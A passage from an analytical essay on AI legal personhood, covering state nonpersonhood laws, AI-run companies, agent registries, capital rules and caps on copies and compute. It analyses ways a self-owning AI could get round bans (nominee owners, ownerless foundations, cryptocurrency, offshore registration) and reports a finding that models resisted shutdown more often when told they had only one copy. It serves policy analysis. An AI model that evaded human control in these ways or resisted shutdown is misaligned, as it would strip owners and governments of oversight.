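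AI was only a secondary concern in the first of these bills, Idaho's. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Wake Forest Law Review, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned other legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Later sponsors were more clearly concerned with AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI-powered robots appointed as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for office.

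| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" for the state's code |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any governmental entity to grant legal personhood to AI and various other things, or to recognise it in them |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |

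Only Idaho and Utah forbid anyone to grant an AI legal personhood. North Dakota's bill began as a similar prohibition, covering corporations and government bodies as well as AI. Legislators replaced the prohibition with a definition of "person", so Liebman doesn't count it as a nonpersonhood statute, although AI Frontiers does. Tennessee's law, which the state House approved by 93 votes to 2 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, is also a definition. A definition settles how judges read the word "person" in statutes, but much of contract and property law comes from court decisions. A Tennessee judge could therefore in theory still treat an AI as a party to a contract, though that's hard to imagine.

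AI systems had no legal rights before these laws, so the laws took none away. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to prevent judges from creating AI personhood case by case.

Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further. They would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from things such as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. The restriction on corporate office matters most for the scenario, because it could affect AIs that run companies for human owners. Oklahoma's House passed a simpler ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill stalled in April, but its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told HPPR, a public radio network, that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas on AI.

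Kentucky may be the next state to deny AIs personhood. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, is proposing a law that would confirm that an AI is not a person and that nobody can use one to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The legislature next meets in January 2027.

### Are the laws coherent?

Liebman, who runs an animal-justice programme at the University of San Francisco, argues that the Idaho and Utah laws fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood, since neither theory reserves personhood for humans. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything the law gives rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of features, such as having basic rights or being answerable for harm, and something can have more or fewer of them. Walt Brooks,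 who sponsored Utah's law, said it identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but Utah still treats corporations as persons.

Liebman concludes that legislators are using personhood to express political and religious views about who matters. He also accuses them of relying on misinformation and urges courts not to leave the personhood of animals and nature entirely to legislatures.

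His criticism works better for animals than for AIs. An orangutan with a right not to be caged raises none of the worries about money and copying that an AI does. A legislature can also have a good reason to treat an AI and a company differently, because a company normally has people behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defends corporate personhood on the grounds that responsibility remains "tethered to identifiable humans", who suffer when the company breaks the law.

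The exception for companies is still a practical problem. Idaho's law preserves the status of any company or other business entity that the state recognised before 1 July 2022, according to the text in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. If that refers to types of company, every new LLC is still a legal person, including one that an AI runs. If it refers only to individual companies that existed on that date, the exception doesn't cover any company founded since. The first reading is much more sensible, but it lets an AI use a company to do nearly everything the statute denies it.

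Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. The two don't strictly conflict, because the company is the person and the AI only manages it, but the ban does little to stop an AI from running a company. AI Frontiers notes that the statutes leave open whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation.

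The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently, even though Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". But any later legislature can repeal the laws, which makes them a weaker safeguard against the scenario. If AI companies became rich enough to influence legislation, they could lobby for repeal, and human owners who expected to profit might help them.

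A blanket ban also rules out forms of personhood that might reduce the danger, such as the limited status that Leibo and colleagues suggest, which would mainly make an AI liable to sanctions. AI Frontiers favors narrow prohibitions instead, for example on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on bank accounts would do more than a definition of "person" to stop an AI from getting rich, at least if the ban also covered accounts in a company's name.

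### *The Rights Monster*

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, take the case against AI personhood much further than state legislators have. Their paper, published on 2 December 2026, considers whether an AI could qualify as a natural or juristic person.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that for natural personhood, an AI would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes experiences that are good or bad for it. Human rights protect someone who can suffer or be happy, and who is still the same person tomorrow. Hoel and Aguirre think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They add that even conscious networks would have the wrong kind of consciousness, because a frontier system increasingly works as a swarm of copies, with no single lasting subject to hold the rights.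 They don't rule out conscious machines, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, calls it inappropriate to deny AIs personhood merely because they run on silicon.

Juristic personhood doesn't require consciousness, so opposing it for AIs requires a different argument. Companies have acquired many person-like rights over several hundred years. If a state allowed "machine corporations" led and run by AIs, Hoel expects the AIs to inherit all of those rights at once, including the right to spend money on elections. He thinks this could begin in 2027 with proposals like Delaware's.

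The rest of the argument is a slippery slope. People sympathise with a talking AI far more easily than with a company, and an AI can argue tirelessly for its own rights. Some AIs would use whatever rights they had to win more, until they had something close to full human personhood, whether or not they deserved it. If that included the vote, AIs could outnumber human voters by making copies of themselves. Hoel adds that giving AIs rights inherently means losing control of them, because the purpose of a right is to free its holder from someone else's control.

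Their recommendations follow from this:

- natural persons should control AI systems;
- AIs should be registered, and their decisions should be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield against liability;
- developers should build "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

The last one is meant to make the denial of rights morally consistent. If an AI can't feel anything, refusing it personhood wrongs nobody. But Salib and Goldstein's case for letting AIs own property rests on what an AI would do to reach its goals, and an AI with the goal of making paperclips is just as dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

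An AI that manages a company does not necessarily inherit the company's rights. A human chief executive can spend a company's money on political advertising, but the money still belongs to the company, and the owners can dismiss the executive. An AI manager of a Delaware AIC would be in the same position. It would become more than a manager only if nobody was able or willing to dismiss it, as in Bayern's company with no members. Hoel and Aguirre are therefore right to make human control a separate demand from the refusal of personhood.

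The history of companies only partly supports the slippery-slope argument. American courts extended corporate rights step by step, often without much public debate, and a state statute couldn't stop the US Supreme Court from doing the same for AI-run companies under the federal constitution. *Tool or Colleague?* notes that arguments for AI rights already follow the pattern of earlier arguments for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees. But after four centuries companies still can't vote, and hardly anyone proposes that they should. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay pointed out that companies have always had articulate advocates, and have used human spokespeople to win rights such as longer copyright terms.

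Letting AIs run companies seems unlikely to lead to AIs voting in the near future, especially while legislators are passing bans by huge majorities. It seems much more likely to lead to AIs influencing elections, since that requires no new rights.

Hoel and Aguirre's alternative would keep people in charge of AI companies, but it wouldn't prevent those companies from taking over most of the work. Hoel wants rights to stay with conscious humans and the organisations they make up, and he allows that those organisations can include AI.

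### What a ban would secure

The clearest benefit of a ban is that an AI's earnings belong to someone else, usually the person or firm that runs it. That owner can spend the money, pay tax on it or leave it to their children. If every AI's earnings went to a human, AIs couldn't slowly buy up the land and power stations, and Korinek's first condition for avoiding a Malthusian race would hold.

A legislature could also decide what happens to wealth that no human claims. In England the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown if nobody else is entitled to it. A similar rule for AIs would send ownerless wealth to the public and give officials a reason to look for it.

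Liability is the benefit legislators mention most often. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, explains that Kentucky's proposal is meant to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used an AI to commit the crime. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argues more broadly that robot rights risk protecting the companies behind today's AI. He thinks the best comparison is corporate rights, which in his view have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters.

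Companies try to avoid liability for their chatbots even without AI personhood. When the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy sued Character.AI over his suicide, the company argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the chatbot was a service, which product-liability law doesn't cover. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on either ground, according to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026). If the chatbot had been a legal person, the company could also have argued that the mother should sue the chatbot instead.

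But a ban on AI personhood doesn't settle which human is liable. Suppose a shop's AI agent defames a rival. The shop, the firm that supplied the agent and the developer of the model could each blame the other two, and perhaps none of them was careless. AI Frontiers warns of this kind of case, in which an AI acts on its own and nobody can prove that a particular human was at fault. Strict liability would solve the problem, because the liable party has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post on the exclusion bills, points out that the law can also hold several parties responsible together. Legislatures can adopt either rule with or without a ban.

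A ban on AI personhood also keeps shutdown simple, mainly for owners. If an AI is property, its owner can switch it off without a hearing. A government trying to do the same faces more obstacles because the owner has constitutional rights. In the United States, the owner could demand a fair procedure and perhaps compensation. A rich company with human owners might fight a shutdown order as hard as a self-owning AI would, and with better legal grounds.

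### Ways around a ban

The biggest gap in refusing AIs personhood is that human-owned companies could still legally run AI workers. In the growth example, a self-owning AI that reinvested its whole surplus grew from 100 copies to about 30,000 in five years. A human-owned company with the same costs and customers, whose shareholders took a fifth of the surplus, would grow by 8% a month instead of 10%. It would have about 10,000 copies after five years and reach 30,000 about fourteen months later. If the shareholders postponed their dividends, it would grow as fast as the self-owning AI. Human ownership of the copies would not help a translator who lost work to them.

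An AI could evade a ban on personhood by using a human as the nominal owner of its company. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) describes Delaware's plan as one with "only a single human needed", and that human could be someone who signs the papers for a fee and never looks at them again. This arrangement depends on the nominee's honesty. Suppose an AI pays somebody $1,000 a month to be the sole owner of a company with $2 million in the bank. The nominee could legally empty the account and take the equivalent of about 167 years of fees. The ban increases this risk for the AI because it can't go to court to enforce the nominee's promise.

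The AI could limit its losses by spreading the money over a hundred companies, each with a different nominee. Each nominee could then take only $20,000, but their fees would total $1.2 million a year, which few businesses with $2 million in assets could afford. Borrowing would be cheaper. A second company with a different nominee could lend the first company its $2 million, secured on everything the first one owned. If the first nominee took the money, the lender could sue, so the two nominees would have to conspire to get away with it. A court that discovered the arrangement might refuse to enforce it, but a personhood ban wouldn't itself give the court a reason to refuse, since both companies have human owners on paper.

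A company doesn't always need an owner, even a nominal one. Danish law allows foundations that own businesses and have no owners themselves, and one of them controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Its board is human, but it shows that large amounts of property can be held for a purpose without any human being entitled to it. If an AI made all of a foundation's decisions and the board approved them without reading them, a statute denying AIs personhood would not apply.

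A ban has even less effect on cryptocurrency controlled by a key that only the AI holds, because the AI can spend the coins without legal title to them. But the coins are most useful to an AI if it can spend them on compute, and officials can locate a cloud company and serve it with a court order.

Owners who defer to their AIs are harder to deal with, because they break no rules and mislead nobody. Suppose an owner earns 8% a year by accepting every decision an AI makes and 5% by occasionally overruling it. After twenty years, $1 million becomes about $4.7 million in the first case and $2.7 million in the second. Most people would learn not to interfere. They could still take the money out or replace the AI, which nobody could do with an ownerless company. This is a safeguard against an AI that starts to behave badly. It helps less against a gradual loss of control, where each decision looks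 sensible at the time but the owner eventually no longer understands the business well enough to run it without the AI.

Hoel and Aguirre's demand for control by natural persons would deal with some of this. A law could dissolve companies that have no human owner, as Delaware's draft does when an AIC has no member, and require that a human be able to overrule the AI. It could also forbid Bayern's company with a thousand powerless members. But a law can't easily make people use their power to intervene, and if it required owners to approve every decision, they would mostly do so without reviewing them.

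### Competition between jurisdictions

A ban in one place may achieve little if an AI company can register somewhere else. Small jurisdictions have the strongest reasons to welcome such companies. Delaware already depends heavily on company taxes and fees. If it attracted a million AI companies and charged each of them $300 a year, it would collect $300 million, or nearly $300 for each of its roughly one million residents. Split among everyone in the United States, the same sum would be less than a dollar per person. Any harm the companies did would fall mostly on people outside Delaware.

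Other states would find it hard to keep these companies out. The US Supreme Court held in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) that a company chartered in one state can make contracts in another unless the second state objects. A state can require outside companies to register before they do local business. But the federal constitution prevents it from shutting out a company that only trades across state lines, as an online business may do. Idaho and Utah could therefore refuse to make an AI a person and still have to let their residents buy from a Delaware company that an AI runs.

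Utah's wording is slightly stronger than Idaho's in this respect. Because Utah's agencies and courts may not "recognize" AI personhood, they would probably have to ignore a foreign law that made an AI itself a person. That reasoning would not apply to an Argentine company with an AI in charge, since the legal person would be the company.

Congress could settle the question for the whole country. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A request for documents is far from legislation, but it suggests Delaware may not be free to decide alone.

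Requiring European countries to recognize one another's companies weakened minimum capital rules within a decade, though neither Danish nor German voters had asked for the change. In the 1990s a Danish couple who planned to do all their business in Denmark formed their company in Britain, where they needed almost no capital, to avoid Denmark's minimum of 200,000 kroner. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999, in the *Centros* case, that Denmark could not refuse to register their branch. Thousands of German businesses then formed British companies to avoid Germany's minimum, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only one euro of capital.

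The same thing could happen with AI companies inside the European Union if one member state allowed them. It could also happen to some extent between the United States and Germany, because German courts rely on a 1954 treaty to recognise companies formed in American states. Courts can usually refuse to apply foreign laws that conflict with basic public policy, and a clear national ban on ownerless AI companies would make it easier for them to do so.

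Refusing recognition can remove limited liability. German courts have treated companies from countries outside these arrangements as partnerships if they are run from Germany, which makes their members personally liable for the debts. This would expose the human owner of an AI company, but an ownerless company has no members to pursue, so a government would have to make somebody else liable, such as whoever set it up or supplies its compute.

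Defenders of permissive laws can reply that a ban just moves the activity offshore, where nobody supervises it. Milei's invitation to AI companies makes this a reasonable worry, but registration is the easiest part of a business to move. A company formed in Buenos Aires might still rent servers in Virginia, keep its money in a New York bank and sell to customers in Germany, and each of those places could set conditions on the company.

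Putting pressure on banks has proved effective. In 2010 the United States passed a law that made foreign banks report their American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than a hundred governments made agreements to help their banks comply. Governments could use the same method to stop banks from serving companies without an identified human owner.

Online gambling is a less encouraging precedent. In 2006 Congress barred banks and payment companies from handling money for illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, which was listed on the London Stock Exchange, left the American market immediately. PokerStars, which was privately owned, stayed and took customers from the companies that obeyed. It grew for almost five years, until prosecutors charged its founder in 2011. An AI population that doubled every seven months could grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

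Access to customers may matter more than where a company is registered. In the earlier table of falling prices, growth stopped at about 14,400 copies. If bans closed three-quarters of that market to self-owning AIs, and prices in the remaining quarter fell in the same way, growth would stop at about 3,600 copies. An offshore AI could get around the bans by selling through a human-owned company, but that company would want a share of the profit, and officials could fine it.

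Restricting access to chips is the strongest control for now. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government alone could stop most large providers from renting to ownerless companies. An AI could still rent from a Chinese provider or through a middleman, and it would need fewer chips each year for the same work as models became more efficient. Compute controls would therefore be better at keeping a self-owning AI small than at preventing it from existing, and they wouldn't restrict the human-owned companies that are buying most of the chips.

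### The five links under a ban

The second column of the table covers a law that only refuses AIs personhood, like the laws of the four states. The third column covers a law that also requires every company to have a human owner who can control it.

| Link | Ban on AI personhood alone | Ban plus required human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI gains economic rights | Weakens it: an AI can't own property directly, but ownerless companies remain possible | Cuts it where governments enforce the rule, apart from hidden nominees and cryptocurrency keys |
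| 2. It earns more than it costs to run | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| 2. It keeps the surplus | Weakens it, for the same reasons as the first link | Cuts it where governments enforce the rule |
| 3. It spends the surplus on compute and copies | Leaves it alone: human owners can buy compute too | Weakens it slightly if owners take some of the profit |
| 4. AIs earn most of what there is | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
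| 4. AIs own most of what there is | Weakens it | Cuts it, though a few people may own nearly everything |
| 5. Humans lose the power to reverse this | Weakens it: owners can switch off their AIs without a hearing | Weakens it further, as long as owners and governments are still willing to intervene |

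## Can registration, capital rules or caps on numbers limit AI companies?

A government that allows AI-run companies could still make each one register, make it hold money to cover harm it might cause, or limit how many copies, companies or chips one owner can have. Human-owned AI companies would mostly comply, because officials would know whom to fine. A self-owning AI would comply only if it needed something the rules controlled, such as a bank account or a cloud server. Some of these rules would only show officials how fast AI companies were growing.

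### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, a human-owned company run by AIs, to solve two identity problems. "Thin" identity means linking an AI's actions to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity means distinguishing one AI agent from another, so that a penalty reaches the agent that misbehaved.

Thick identity is harder, as they show with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose courts blame Anna for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty keeps the money, so courts have to punish both. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair, or something in between. Palisade Research found that models which sometimes resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said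 the computer held their only copy.

Arbel and colleagues don't try to find out which AIs share goals. They expect control of money to sort the AIs into groups:

1. The government issues the new company with a secret digital key, and the human owner gives the key to an AI manager.
2. The manager gives other AIs tokens with narrower powers. One token might let a copy read network settings but not change them, and another might let a copy spend up to $100.
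3. Anything an AI signs with the key or a valid token binds the company, which can't argue afterwards that the AI exceeded its authority.
4. If the company breaks the law, a court takes its money, including the money it needs for compute.

A manager that shares the key with an AI that has different goals will soon lose the company's money, so managers have a reason to be careful, and companies with careless managers go bankrupt. The A-corps that survive should therefore be groups of AIs with similar goals, and fining one of these companies should deter the right agents.

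This sorting would take time, and a careless A-corp could hurt many people before it ran out of money. For it to work, the AIs also need to lose something when the company does. The human owner can take the profits at any time, and an AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect them. Arbel and colleagues suggest in a footnote that owners might let their AIs spend some of the company's assets on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. That would strengthen the incentive, but the AIs would then control money that no human expected to get back, which is a step towards self-ownership.

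### What the registry would record

A national registry would list every A-corp, its human owners and its public key. A bank could check an agent's signature against the registry in milliseconds, much as a browser checks a website. The registry could also publish limits on each agent's authority, such as committing the company to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A deal outside those limits would not go through.

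Requiring owners to be disclosed would be a bigger change than the technology. Many American states let people form an LLC without saying who owns it, and the federal government has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. An A-corp would have to name its owners at the start, and a sale of ownership would take effect only when the registry recorded it. This would rule out Bayern's company with no members, though it wouldn't stop an AI from using a nominee as the owner.

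Argentina's bill has no such registry. It would require an automated company to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for the harm its agents cause. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this "a label, not a leash", because a victim may never find out which company's agents were responsible.

The same article proposes credentials that the government can revoke. If banks and suppliers checked the registry, a company with revoked credentials couldn't sign contracts or move money. Revocation would be a quick way to stop a company that had become dangerous, and it would work even on an AI that ignored court orders.

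### Would agents outside the registry run out of money?

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI operating outside the system would be "unbanked". They compare a stolen model file to DNA in a test tube, because neither can do anything until somebody supplies the resources it needs. A company selling compute would rather deal with an A-corp, which it could sue for not paying.

A seller who is paid in advance doesn't need to sue for payment, which weakens this argument. An AI with cryptocurrency could pay for each month's compute before using it. It would have trouble borrowing, but it might not need to.

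Arbel and colleagues accept that the market won't do enough by itself. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator. Some agents will lie about who they are, and some customers will also want secrecy or prefer not to ask. So they argue that the law should eventually require agents that act in public to belong to an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm.

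Without such a law, each seller that turned away unregistered agents would lose business to sellers that accepted them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Many people's choices, rather than any single actor, determine how open the AI agents' economy is to the human one. They therefore expect a very open agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

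Even an incomplete boycott would raise an unregistered AI's costs. In the growth example, a copy cost $10,000 to start and $2,000 a month to run, and earned $3,000 a month. If running costs were 25% higher for unregistered copies, each copy's monthly surplus would fall from $1,000 to $500, and their monthly growth from 10% to 5%. If running costs were 50% higher, they would stop growing.

A small extra cost would matter more under competition. In the earlier table of falling prices, each copy earned $2,187 a month once there were 8,000 of them. At that level, a registered copy would still make a profit, but an unregistered one that paid 10% more would lose money. The registry could therefore keep self-owning AIs out of ordinary markets fairly well if registered companies were already competing there. It would be much less effective in criminal markets, where those companies wouldn't compete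 and earnings could stay high.

An AI could also get its compute through a registered company with a cooperative owner. And nothing in the registry would limit how large registered A-corps grow, or how fast. Arbel and colleagues answer that voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or license them to grow only as they proved trustworthy. The registry would supply the records for such a licence, but voters would have to introduce it while they still had the power to do so.

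### Identifiers without a new kind of company

Agents could carry identifiers without any change to company law. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It would work like an aircraft's registration, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests using identifiers to connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

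*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that divides a harmful task among sub-agents. If each sub-agent had an identifier, investigators would have a better chance of connecting their actions. Officials could also shut down the harmful agents and leave the rest running. But attackers could use the identifiers to find particular agents and the people behind them.

These identifiers provide thin identity but are less useful for thick identity, because an instance may exist for only a few minutes and own nothing a court could take. An A-corp lasts longer than its agents and has assets.

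Several governments began work on identifying agents in 2026. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let people register a code for an agent acting on their behalf (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). A shared register would link the code to the person. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, said it wouldn't give agents identities of their own (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*).

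The warning in that headline came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete and contradictory. One of its managers, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone wouldn't make an agent secure, and that agents would need to be able to prove their identity and sign documents about as securely as a national ID card allows. The A-corp's key is meant to do this. A registry without such a key could make matters worse, because people might trust any agent that quoted a registered code.

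China has gone furthest towards a general identity system for AI agents. In June it published a national standard that includes identity codes for them, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). State television said the standard would also cut companies' costs and help them launch products sooner. A good identity system may therefore help AI companies grow faster, since customers are more willing to deal with an agent they can identify.

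American plans are at an earlier stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, asked the public how to identify agents, decide what they may do, and keep records that nobody can later disown. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill for a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to behave like fiduciaries, putting their users' interests first (CBS News, June, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). In August an intelligence official, Doug Cossa, said the government's own agencies still had no common system for identifying agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

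None of these schemes will catch an agent that pretends to be a person. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, notes that an agent working inside its user's browser may look exactly like the user. He advises businesses to put safeguards on important actions as well, such as a spending cap, a confirmation request, and a way to undo the transaction. These safeguards work even when nobody knows who or what is making the request. But they protect individual customers, and wouldn't stop an AI company from getting rich through millions of small, harmless sales.

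### How splitting defeats capital requirements

Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would create a new A-corp for every copy, because registering and funding each one would cost money. They note that AT&T hasn't divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But Claudio Zucca concludes in a November 2026 paper, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that splitting is so cheap for AI entities that requiring each one to hold a minimum amount of capital becomes ineffective.

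Suppose a firm has $10 million and uses 100 AI agents to run 100 small warehouses. Each agent has a 1% chance a year of causing an accident that costs other people $2 million, so the firm can expect one accident a year on average. It could keep all the warehouses in one company, or divide the warehouses and the money equally among several companies.

| Companies | Money in each | Paid after one accident | Average payments a year | Saved by halving the accident rate |
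|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $2 million | About $2 million | About $1 million |
| 20 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $490,000 | $243,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The firm has the same total capital in every row. If it were split into 100 companies, it would satisfy a rule that each must hold $100,000, but its victims would recover only 5% of their losses. Splitting it into only 20 companies would still spare it about three-quarters of the cost, which fits Zucca's finding that entities made up of a few units keep most of the protection.

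Splitting also makes accidents more likely. Suppose better monitoring would cost $500,000 a year and prevent $1 million in harm by halving the accident rate. The undivided firm would buy it, but the divided firms wouldn't, because they would save less than it cost.

A higher capital minimum could solve this, but each of the 100 companies would need $2 million to pay for one accident. That is $200 million in total, compared with $10 million for the undivided firm. Registration costs wouldn't prevent the splitting, because the firm saves about $1.5 million a year by having 20 companies. Each extra company would have to cost almost $80,000 a year to cancel out that saving.

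Human businesses have done the same thing on a small scale. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a New York taxi owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian one of the cabs had hit.

Zucca would pool liability across all entities under common control. In the example, the victim of an accident at any warehouse could then claim against the full $10 million, so the firm would gain nothing by splitting. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure that could have a similar effect. AIs would run operating companies inside a holding company that humans control and that is ultimately liable. A pilot with European limited companies is in preparation. The arrangement would fail if owners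 could create many holding companies with little money in each, so the law would still have to take account of who controlled them.

Brensing also mentions Okuno and Okuno's proposal for a single LLC divided into legally separate "series", one for each use of an AI model. Each series would hold its own assets and bear its own liability. This would be convenient for the owner, but it would also give them an easy, lawful way to split the company.

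Adding up liability across companies works best when humans own them. A self-owning AI might run a hundred companies that had no owner in common, or no owner at all. To treat them as one, a court would have to find that the same AI controlled them all. Copies of the AI would make that hard to prove, so thick identity matters for capital rules too.

### When every company uses the same model

The warehouse accidents in the example happen independently, so the undivided firm's $10 million is almost always enough. But if all the agents run on the same model, a single defect could make them all fail at once.

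Suppose there is a 0.4% chance each year that a defect causes an accident at all 100 warehouses, doing $200 million of harm in total. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. The undivided firm would pass that test with its $10 million, because it would go bankrupt in fewer than one year in 200. Fixing the defect would prevent an average of $800,000 in harm a year, but it would save the firm only $40,000, since the firm can't lose more than it has. Zucca objects to judging capital rules only by whether companies stay solvent, because a rule can make bankruptcy rare and still give a firm almost no reason to prevent the worst accident.

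If 50 unrelated firms like this one used the same model, the defect would cause $10 billion in harm, and the firms together could pay only $500 million. Adding up liability across companies under common control wouldn't help, because these firms have different owners. The developer is in the best position to find the defect but, under current law, bears only a small part of the cost.

Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has some reason to lend carefully. An AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model couldn't pay, or $9.5 billion in the example. The developer would have to bear the full harm if nobody could observe how much safety work it did. Zucca would also make developers hold capital to pay such claims.

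A capital requirement for developers might be reasonable for a large company that sells access to its model. It's harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, since the developer earns little from each user and may be in another country. A strict rule could also leave the market to the few developers that can afford the capital, so more companies would depend on the same models.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release share a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. A registry of these hashes could at least show how many companies depended on one model, and so how serious the problem was. It would miss some companies, because even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, though the defect may remain.

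### Would capital rules slow growth?

A fixed minimum capital requirement for each company would hardly affect a large one. If the minimum were $100,000, a company with 1,000 copies of an AI agent would have to set aside only $100 for each copy.

A requirement that rose with the number of copies would slow growth much more. If a company had to hold $5,000 in reserve for each copy, adding a copy would take $15,000 instead of $10,000. In the growth example, that would reduce growth from 10% a month to 6.7%, so the number of copies would double in about eleven months instead of seven. A company in a dangerous business might need a reserve of $100,000 for each copy, which would reduce its growth to below 1% a month.

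Capital rules can limit growth mainly in businesses that can do a lot of damage. A translation company would need very little capital, and its AIs could still replace human translators. The reserves would also remain the company's property and could earn interest, so if the company owned itself, the rule would make it save.

Delaware's requirement that owners top up an AI company's capital would help only if the owners had money, and the entities that own companies in the trial might have very little.

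### Caps on copies

Shulman and Bostrom explain why societies might want to limit the reproduction of digital minds. Most countries let people have as many children as they like and give every child the same basic rights. This works because humans reproduce slowly. If AI copies had votes or a guaranteed income, governments would have to limit either the copying or what each copy could claim.

AIs with only economic rights couldn't vote or claim benefits, so concern about their copies doing either wouldn't justify a cap on the number of copies. The case for a cap would depend on how the copies affected wages and property.

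A cap on copies would be hard to define. One instance might serve fifty customers at once, and a company could stop a thousand copies at noon and start a thousand others a second later. A company could also get around the cap by making each copy more powerful.

Suppose an AI company spends $4 million a month on compute, enough to run 2,000 copies of the kind in the growth example and make a monthly profit of $2 million. If the law allowed it only 1,000 copies, it could switch to a larger model that needed twice as much compute per copy. Each copy would then cost $4,000 a month, and if it earned $5,500, the company would make a profit of $1.5 million. The cap would cut its profit by a quarter, but the company would use as much compute as before and could keep growing. It might also be harder to supervise, because larger models tend to be more capable.

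### Caps on companies

A limit on the number of AI companies per owner would make splitting harder. In the warehouse example, if the limit were one, the firm would need 19 more people to act as owners of its 20 companies. Paying them $1,000 a month each would cost $228,000 a year, and the firm would still come out almost $1.3 million ahead. The main risk would be that one of them might take the $500,000 in their company. Adding up liability across the companies would be a better solution, because it removes the reason to split.

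Such a limit also wouldn't stop a single company from growing until it ran a million copies of an AI and owned half the country's farmland. And it wouldn't apply to a company without an owner, unless the law also required every company to have one.

Estonia is considering a cap on AI agents. At first, each person would be able to register one agent and companies none, according to Daily Baltic. An earlier version let both register several, but the government changed it so that it could test the system first. Because the cap applies to registered agents, it would not by itself stop one of them from starting a hundred unregistered ones.

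### Caps on compute

Compute is better to limit because it is physical and a company needs it whether it runs many small copies or a few large ones. Brensing cites work by Heim and colleagues on how regulators could use computing infrastructure to see what AI developers are doing, decide who gets resources, and enforce rules. Somebody would have to keep track of the chips. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, the simplest method would be to require large cloud providers to report what each customer uses and to refuse to supply more than the limit.

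Customers could open several accounts under different names, so providers would have to find out who controlled them. Splitting raises the same problem, and a registry of beneficial owners would help. An AI could also buy its own chips or rent them from a provider in a country without a cap.

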